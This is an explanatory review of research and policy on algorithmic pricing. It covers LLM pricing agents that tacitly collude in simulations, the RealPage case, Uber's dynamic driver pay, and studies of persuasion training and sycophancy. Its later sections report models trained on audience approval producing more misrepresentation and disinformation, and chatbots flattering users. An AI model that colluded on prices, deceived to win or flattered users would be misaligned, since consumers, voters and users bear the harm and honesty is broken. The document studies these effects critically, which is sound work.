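The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024). In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Software that just predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too, so this suggests the increase came from how the programs responded to each other. The evidence is weaker than an experiment because the stations chose whether to adopt the software, though it concerns real customers.

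Q-learning is poorly suited to a real shop because it needs long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models don't need that training.

### Language models told only to make a profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for both sellers. In each round, an agent received its costs, a price ceiling, its notes from the previous round, and a record of prices and its own sales for up to 100 past rounds. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

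Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. A shop owner could write either sentence without thinking of collusion. The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

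The agents' notes sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with one of the warnings and reran the next round. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Such warnings can't be the whole explanation for the high prices, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with lower prices that lasted several rounds, which fits a pattern of retaliation. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

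### Unequal sellers and more of them

Real competitors rarely use identical software with identical aims. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions in experiments with DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They told patient agents to value next-round profit at 95% of current profit, and myopic agents to count only current profit. Each row of the table averages ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 |
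|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
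| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Prices never settled in the Q-learning and five-agent markets, so those rows give the lowest price in the final round.

Differences in patience or data cut the price increase by more than half but didn't remove it, although in theory a single myopic seller should bring prices down to the competitive level. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

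The last three rows understate the increase because adding sellers lowers the competitive price, to about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five under the same demand formula. Compared with those prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. With three sellers, the agents charged exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge.

Keppo and colleagues also ran a smaller check with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 36% for a patient agent paired with a myopic one and 42% for agents with unequal data. Differences between sellers still lowered prices, but from a much higher starting point.

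Models from different companies also behave differently. Lee tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted so high that too many customers bought nothing. Having four sellers therefore doesn't guarantee competition. Mixing the models made no significant difference on average, though a market with one of each was less collusive than the average market where all sellers used the same model.

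Lee also found that the seller who raises prices may not be the one who profits most. Gemini tended to set the highest price in mixed markets, while DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and earned more. A regulator that looked for the most profitable firm could therefore blame the wrong one for the high prices.

### Can an instruction prevent it?

Because language models follow written instructions, a firm could tell its agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell to $1.04, barely above cost.

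A warning worked less well in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026). Garra first repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the wording about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the wording about selling more, the average price was below the competitive level.

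The warning reduced the high prices but didn't eliminate them. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another seller that set its prices at random lowered them further. Damages are also more practical because a firm that benefits from high prices has little reason to write the warning, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

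### The same objective, different prices

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues used a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale, so the competitive price is close to cost. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against itself. After ten million rounds, prices were near cost in 25 of the 28. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried. When it played against itself, prices stayed near the ceiling.

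This is good evidence that software can maximise profit without keeping prices high. It is less reassuring for customers before the algorithms settle, because those that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000 rounds to do so, or nearly 70 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

Whether language-model agents kept prices high depended on how the researchers set them up. In one arrangement, the agents chose a price every round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices. They kept prices high, and buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other, the agents saw a summary of their own results and chose a mixture of prices to use for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Prices fell close to cost, and buyers received 95% of the gains. The total gains are fixed in this market, so everything the sellers gained from higher prices came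 from buyers. That would be extraction if the buyers could not easily do without the product.

Further tests, in a market where the products differ, suggest that the information agents receive explains much of the contrast. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the price increase. Asking for a mixture of prices instead of a single one made almost no difference. But hiding prices does not reliably keep them down. In one run where only one agent could see its rival's prices, the other inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and raised its prices to follow its rival's.

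*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows mathematically that prices converge to the competitive level when sellers include rivals' prices in their estimates of demand. Ignoring rivals did not reliably lead to collusion, and it cost sellers revenue. These results are compatible with the earlier findings, despite the apparent conflict, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers always choose the price that looks best for the next round, apart from small random experiments. They use rivals' prices only to predict sales, whereas a patient agent can also use them to detect a price cut and retaliate.

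An instruction to maximise profit therefore doesn't determine what customers will pay. High prices are more likely when there are few sellers and they are similar, patient and able to watch one another, although Lee's results show that the choice of model can affect prices more than the number of sellers does.

A firm might also adopt such an agent for the opposite reason, to compete harder. The agents that worked from summaries earned 71–72% of all profits against four of the standard algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. Prices might rise only once the firm's rivals had installed the software too, much as margins did at the German petrol stations.

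### Evidence from real companies

Several companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues list the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu. Keppo and colleagues add a small shop where Anthropic let Claude set the prices. They wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so the evidence on language models still comes from simulations.

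The closest field evidence covers AI pricing in general. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, who found that the share of pricing jobs that were AI jobs had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Markups could have grown faster at these firms because the software weakened competition or judged demand better, or because firms already gaining market power were the ones that invested in it.

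### RealPage and shared data

The best-known legal case involves a different mechanism, the use of competitors' confidential data. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products collected confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to all of them. The products also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up.

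The agents in the experiments had no common supplier and no confidential data about each other. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement. The government could challenge RealPage's contracts with landlords, but there is no such agreement between two programs that learn separately. The cases may also differ in intent. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices. If so, their conduct was closer to that of a traditional cartel than to an unintended result of optimisation.

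RealPage and the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement in November 2025. With narrow exceptions, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price cuts must apply equally to price rises. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years. The terms last seven years but could end after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reports that they include no financial penalty.

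Critics think the terms are too weak. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams that using public data to fix prices is still price fixing. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, doubted that the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules and asked the department to explain how each term would do so (AAI, 2026). Perlman (2026) reported in May, in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, that the government had told the court the deal fully resolves the problem.

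Keppo and colleagues' experiment only loosely resembles the settlement, although they regard their result on unequal data as support for the government's approach. In the experiment, one agent could no longer see its rival's prices while the other still could, but the settlement restricts the data for every user. The tests in which Bichler and colleagues hid prices from both sellers are closer to the settlement, and about half of the price increase remained in those tests. Landlords can also still see the rents that their competitors advertise.

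Renters brought a separate case against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court approved settlements with them in October 2026. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The payments therefore don't show whether or by how much the software raised rents. If it did raise them, the higher rents would come close to extraction, since tenants cannot easily refuse an increase when moving is expensive and nearby landlords use the same software.

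### Personal prices and new laws

A single seller can also use software to charge customers different prices for the same product based on their personal data, a practice critics call surveillance pricing. The seller must predict reasonably well who will pay more, but does not need to coordinate with other sellers.

New Jersey banned surveillance pricing in July 2026 and suspended new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the New York City Council also approved a ban in November. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026) describes state rules on algorithmic pricing as an increasingly complex patchwork.

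Opponents think some of these laws will backfire. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that vague and inconsistent rules leave companies unsure what is legal. R Street Institute's *Consumers May Emerge as Collateral Damage when Lawmakers Target Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) warns that limits on personalised prices could hurt the people they are meant to protect. Economic theory gives this warning some support. Kostas Bimpikis and colleagues (2024), cited by Keppo and colleagues, showed that restricting firms' data about consumers can leave consumers worse off when firms compete. A shop might use such data to win over a rival's customers with discounts, but it might also use the data to charge loyal customers more, as the insurers in the earlier example did.

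The agents in the experiments charged every customer the same price and needed no data except prices that any competitor could see, so banning personalised prices or the sharing of confidential data would not affect them.

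## Ride-hailing pay set by algorithm

Pricing software usually sets only what customers pay, but on ride-hailing platforms such as Uber it also sets what drivers earn, and the company keeps the difference. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, says this leaves drivers unable to see how their pay is set, influence it or challenge it. It is extraction if Uber uses this power to take more from people who can't easily refuse. Uber replies that its average share of fares has stayed the same and that drivers can turn down any trip.

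### From a fixed rate to an offer

When Uber arrived in the UK, fares depended on a trip's distance and duration, and the company took a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed. Uber began to quote fares in advance, using the predicted time and distance. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer in the rest of the country. Software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

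Uber had already begun to set drivers' pay by algorithm in many American cities. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), the company said this gave drivers more control because they could see the pay and destination before accepting a ride. Drivers had been asking for this information.

At invented rates of £2 a mile and 25p a minute, the fare for an eight-mile trip that lasts 32 minutes is £16 + £8 = £24.

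| How Uber sets the prices | Passenger pays | Driver gets | Uber keeps | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates, 25% commission | £24 | £18 | £6 | 25% |
| Higher fare, 25% commission | £30 | £22.50 | £7.50 | 25% |
| Separate prices | £30 | £18 | £12 | 40% |
| Separate prices, lower offer | £30 | £16 | £14 | 47% |

A higher fare also raises the driver's pay if the commission is fixed, but not necessarily if the fare and the pay are set separately. In the third row, the driver earns the same £18 as at the start, but Uber keeps twice as much.

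Averaging Uber's share across trips can hide this. Suppose Uber also sells a short trip for £10 and pays the driver £9. Its share is 10% on that trip and 40% on the long one, an average of 25%. But it keeps £13 of the £40 the two passengers paid, or 32.5%.

### What drivers' own records showed

Uber does not show drivers what a passenger paid for a trip, and it bars them from asking. But British and EU law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, used this right on behalf of 258 British drivers, whose records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files and no trip numbers, so Binns and colleagues matched payments to trips by timestamp.

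Hourly pay depends on which time counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
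| Uber's share of the fare (mean) | 25% | 25% | none |
| Uber's share of the fare (median) | 25% | 29% | +4 points |
| Fares minus drivers' pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 | +38% |

The first two rows compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' expenses, such as fuel and insurance. Dividing one row by the other suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have fallen only to about £21.50. Roughly four fifths of the drop therefore came from longer waits, and a fifth from lower pay for time on jobs.

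Uber's mean share stayed the same because the company kept a larger share of expensive fares and a smaller share of cheap ones. On some trips it kept over half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Drivers earned less per minute on the trips where Uber's share was highest.

The 38% rise in the last row probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier period begins in January 2020, when the commission was still 20%, and leaves out the year just before the change because Uber's records for that year lacked usable fares. Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting this figure for inflation, although British prices rose sharply in those years.

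The records of 114 drivers covered the full year before and the full year after the change. Of these drivers, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, and the average for all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger fall than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike the earlier ones, are not adjusted for inflation. It also concludes that inequality between drivers grew, because those whose pay rose and those whose pay fell had earned similar amounts before the change but not after it. This is weak evidence, because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay had risen or fallen, and groups formed that way are bound to diverge.

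Binns and colleagues tested how predictable pay was by training a statistical model on one year's trips, with more than 60 facts about each, and using it to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Experienced drivers' sense of a good trip may suddenly have become outdated. Pay seems to have become predictable again afterwards, since a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024. Oddly, a model trained on 2019 also did well for 2024, at 0.83. Uber changed what its records contained in February 2022, which may have distorted the 2022 model and exaggerated the drop in predictability.

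Uber told the BBC that some of the claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). In a fuller statement, published in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said British drivers took home over £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier. Total pay could have risen while hourly pay fell if more people were driving or if they worked longer hours.

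The two sides also calculate Uber's share differently. Uber subtracts passenger discounts, but Binns and colleagues do not, because they regard the full fare as what Uber thinks the trip is worth. If the passenger in the third row of the first table had a £5 discount, Uber's share would be £7 by its own method and £12 by theirs. Their choice is debatable, since Uber never receives the £5.

### Different pay for similar work

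*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, by the law professor Veena Dubal (2023), gave this kind of pay its name. The term means paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on such things as location, behaviour and demand. It covers how jobs are allocated as well as what each one pays, because a driver who waits longer for a job earns less per hour.

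"Discrimination" here has the same sense as in "price discrimination", where a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. An employer can do the reverse and pay each worker as little as that worker will accept. Platforms have the data to try this because, as Kala (2025) explains, drivers reveal their preferences whenever they log in, wait, or accept or reject a job. Suppose one driver would do the eight-mile trip for £14 and another would want at least £18. To attract both at a fixed rate, the platform would have to pay each of them £18, but if it knew each driver's minimum, it could pay the first £4 less. Drivers cannot do the same to the platform, because they can only guess how it sets their pay.

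Dubal doubts that more accurate software would solve the problem. Amazon's delivery contractors, for example, lost bonuses when cameras in their vans recorded being cut off by another car as the driver's fault. A White House handbook treated this as a technical error. Dubal asks whether the harm lies instead in a pay system that lets Amazon control people it does not employ, and proposes a ban on algorithmic wage discrimination, which workers could not waive.

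In reply to Dubal, Uber said, "We do not tailor individual fares for individual drivers", according to HRM Asia's *Is AI data causing wage discrimination for gig economy employees?* In February 2024, however, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company was targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns". Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* reports that Uber said Khosrowshahi had meant drivers' preferences, and that it does not use personal data to set individual prices. Khosrowshahi's statement and Uber's denial can both be true if the software determines who sees a trip but not what the trip pays, a practice that Dubal's definition would still cover.

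Outsiders have little evidence on whether Uber pays two drivers differently for the same trip. WFDD (2023) describes one informal test in which two brothers opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. In the British data, drivers whose hourly pay held up had accepted a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. One would expect the opposite if the software mainly exploited drivers who accept any trip. The pattern fits better with some drivers' suspicion that the app sends fewer jobs to people who refuse them, though the difference was small.

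A personalised system could also widen gaps between social groups without anyone intending it. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) found that ride-hailing drivers' hourly pay varied with race or ethnicity, time on the platform and working hours. The researchers did not have enough data to separate discrimination from other causes.

### What else could have lowered pay

The most obvious alternative explanation is that more people were driving. Drivers at the researchers' workshop complained of thousands of newcomers, and more drivers sharing the same number of passengers would each wait longer. Since waiting accounts for most of the fall in hourly pay, this could matter more than the pricing algorithm. But Uber has some control over how many drivers it recruits. Extra drivers let it offer passengers faster pick-ups and cost it very little because it doesn't pay them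 to wait, so the company can leave their waiting time out of what it optimises for.

An analyst named Sherman estimated that Uber's American share had reached 40% by late 2023, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. Uber called the estimate misleading and says its average is around 20% after subtracting the insurance it carries for drivers. Insurance is a real cost, so it may explain much of the disagreement. It is less likely to explain the British results, because Binns and colleagues list insurance among drivers' own expenses. However, they assume that Uber's other costs per trip stayed stable, without having data on them.

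A change in the mix of trips could also have raised Uber's revenue, since the company keeps a larger share of expensive fares. The averages do not adjust for this.

The participants were 258 of about 100,000 British drivers. They had signed up with a campaigning organisation, so they were not a random sample. Uber supplied the records between October 2023 and December 2024, after the change, when drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to volunteer. The sample resembled the wider workforce in sex and was only somewhat younger, but that is weak evidence that its members' pay had changed in the same way.

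Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Comparing London with places that switched later would have helped, but Uber has not published the dates. The start date is also disputed. Worker Info Exchange International says in *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* that British commissions became variable in 2022. If so, part of the "before" year was already under the new system.

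### Extraction or better matching?

Suppose the passenger on the eight-mile trip would have paid up to £35, and the driver's time and fuel are worth £12. The trip then creates £23 of value, however the three parties divide it.

| Prices | Passenger gains | Driver gains | Uber gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £24 fare, £18 pay | £11 | £6 | £6 | £23 |
| £30 fare, £18 pay | £5 | £6 | £12 | £23 |
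| £30 fare, £16 pay | £5 | £4 | £14 | £23 |

If the trip would have happened anyway, the new prices only move money to Uber, at first from the passenger and then from the driver too.

Setting fares and driver pay separately can also make new trips possible. A passenger might be willing to pay up to £15 for a trip to a distant suburb with a £12 fare. At a 25% commission, the driver would get £9 and refuse the trip, because it would cost them £11. If Uber pays the driver £13 instead, the trip goes ahead and creates £4 of value. Uber loses £1 but can recover that on other trips. The British records include trips on which Uber paid out more than the fare, so this may be happening in some cases. Researchers would need to know how many more requests drivers accepted, how long passengers waited, and what drivers could have earned in other jobs to tell whether total value grew, but the study measured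 none of these.

It is also unclear how freely drivers can refuse rides. Uber shows them the pay first and lets them decline. But in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Leaving is also harder for someone who has already paid to get set up as a driver. Still, newcomers kept joining, which suggests that Uber looked better to them than their alternatives.

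The British study therefore supports the claim that Uber gained while most drivers in the sample lost. The case for calling this extraction is strongest for long-standing drivers with few other options. That case would be much weaker if the new prices had led to many trips that would not otherwise have happened.

### Lawsuits and the Platform Work Directive

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the claim relies on Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which protects people from fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (Noovo Info, 2026) reports that Oxera, a consultancy hired by the claimant, estimated that 66.7% of British drivers had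 lost an average of £5,337 a year and 48% of Dutch drivers an average of €7,508. These averages cover only the drivers who lost money. Uber rejects the allegations.

The month before, the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber about €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them. Uber said it would appeal. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's automated system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A system that treats all absences alike in this way can punish strikers even if nobody designed it to.

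The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than these cases. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that it presumes workers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them and consult their representatives before changing those systems, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers can also contest significant decisions and have a person review them. The directive does not limit how much of a fare a platform may keep.

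Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, but only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The International Labour Organization has adopted its first treaty on platform work, but governments still have to ratify it.

American law leaves platforms more freedom. Fordham Law News reports Dubal's view that personalised pay is legal if it complies with minimum-wage and discrimination law. Colorado requires ride-hailing apps to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Making drivers employees would give them a wage floor, but the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* argues that companies could still personalise pay above it. The paper's reasons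 are that the minimum wage is low and the law makes exceptions for waiting time. Platforms that must pay drivers for waiting have a reason not to recruit more than they need.

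## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

A company can train a language model to persuade people by rewarding messages that win a sale, a vote or a like. If small untruths help a message win, the model may learn to produce them even though nobody wants it to. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulated customers, voters and social media users.

### Training on the winners

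El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign messages for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or article.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and makes the winning one more likely, by reducing

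loss = −log P(winning message | item)

Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages:

loss = −log P(winning message | item) − Σ log P(comment *i* | item, both messages)

A vote shows only which message won, while a comment might reveal that a shopper liked the list of colours but not the tone.

El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. The audience chose the trained version between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be an even contest. Models trained with text feedback did slightly better on average.

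### Small rates and large percentages

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| Harm | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
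| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism in campaign messages | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Populism in campaign messages | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
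| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The largest increase was 188.6%, with Qwen's posts containing disinformation rising from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. The 57.1% rise in misrepresentation was from about 9 pitches to 15. With text feedback, Llama's social media posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57.

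The same rough test used for the hiring gaps suggests that chance could explain most of these changes when each is taken alone. Only three of the 20 pass the usual threshold of 1.96: Qwen's two increases in disinformation on social media, and Llama's larger decrease. The test treats the messages before and after training as separate samples, although they concern the same items, so a test that accounted for this might detect more. Nearly all the changes go in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, though the comparisons are not all independent because each untrained rate is used in two of them.

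Two of the three headline results in El and Zou's abstract combine figures from different models or training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing are both for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the second from text feedback. In the election result, the 4.9% gain in votes is for Llama with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4% in votes. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5% in engagement, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement.

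These gains are also percentage points above an even split. The "6.3% increase in sales" means the simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

### Did the models win by misleading people?

El and Zou describe their result as "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment", where alignment means roughly honest and safe behaviour. Some of their examples fit this description. In one, a sales pitch written after training with text feedback said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

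However, the models could often win without becoming more harmful. After Llama was trained with text feedback, its posts won 52.4% of the audience's choices, even though fewer contained disinformation. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. On average, the trained models beat their untrained versions by about as much as before or more, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism rose in all eight comparisons that measured them, and the other harms rose in only five of 12.

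El and Zou also tested the pitches on 38 people, who chose between two pitches for each of 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make pitches more persuasive to people, although the significance test treats all 925 choices as independent when each person made about 24 of them. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches as misleading, so probably only about one of the 49 was. When people preferred the trained model's pitch, it must usually have been for some other reason, such as style.

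Some of the 20 characters in the simulated audience came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Real customers can return a disappointing product or warn others about it, and El and Zou acknowledge that such reactions might discourage invented claims.

The tests GPT-4o applied were also crude. The disinformation test flags any number that is not in the source. It catches a post that changed "at least 78" deaths to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a lie that contains no numbers. The populism test flags charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which an honest candidate might use. The tests are therefore weak measures of harm, even though GPT-4o seems to have applied them fairly well, since human reviewers agreed with it on 88 of 100 sample messages.

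The experiment also can't show that competition caused the changes. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and a monopolist could also train a model on its customers' choices. One useful control would be to train the models on messages that the audience had rated one at a time, and another would be to use messages picked at random. Without those controls, the results fit the argument about what the training objective leaves out better than the one about competition, because the training rewarded popularity and gave no separate weight to accuracy.

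Both models are small by current standards. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini to write pitches and posts, but did not report how often these were harmful. OpenAI's system blocked training on the election data.

### Flattery that users prefer

Companies already train chatbots partly on users' approval, and people may approve of answers that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

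The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the three sets of questions. That set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

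Another test, ELEPHANT, depends less on a forum's opinion, because a model that agrees with each side of a moral conflict in turn is judging poorly whoever was right. *When the market asks no price* reports that language models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases.

To measure the effects on people, Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them. On a seven-point scale, those with the chatbot that took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 1,605 others who read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Telling people whether the reply came from a person or an AI did not significantly change these effects.

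Even so, people rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, and those who talked to the flattering chatbot were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trains a chatbot on such ratings gets none from the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention that person's point of view.

The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. It measured intentions, and nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on approval. They infer that such training has probably already made chatbots more flattering, and that companies have little reason to change this. Companies do sometimes act, though. A news report that Cheng and colleagues cite describes the withdrawal in 2025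 of an update that had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree.

Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though loneliness could have caused the heavier use. The paper also cites two reviews of randomised trials in which chatbots built for therapy seemed to reduce depression and anxiety.

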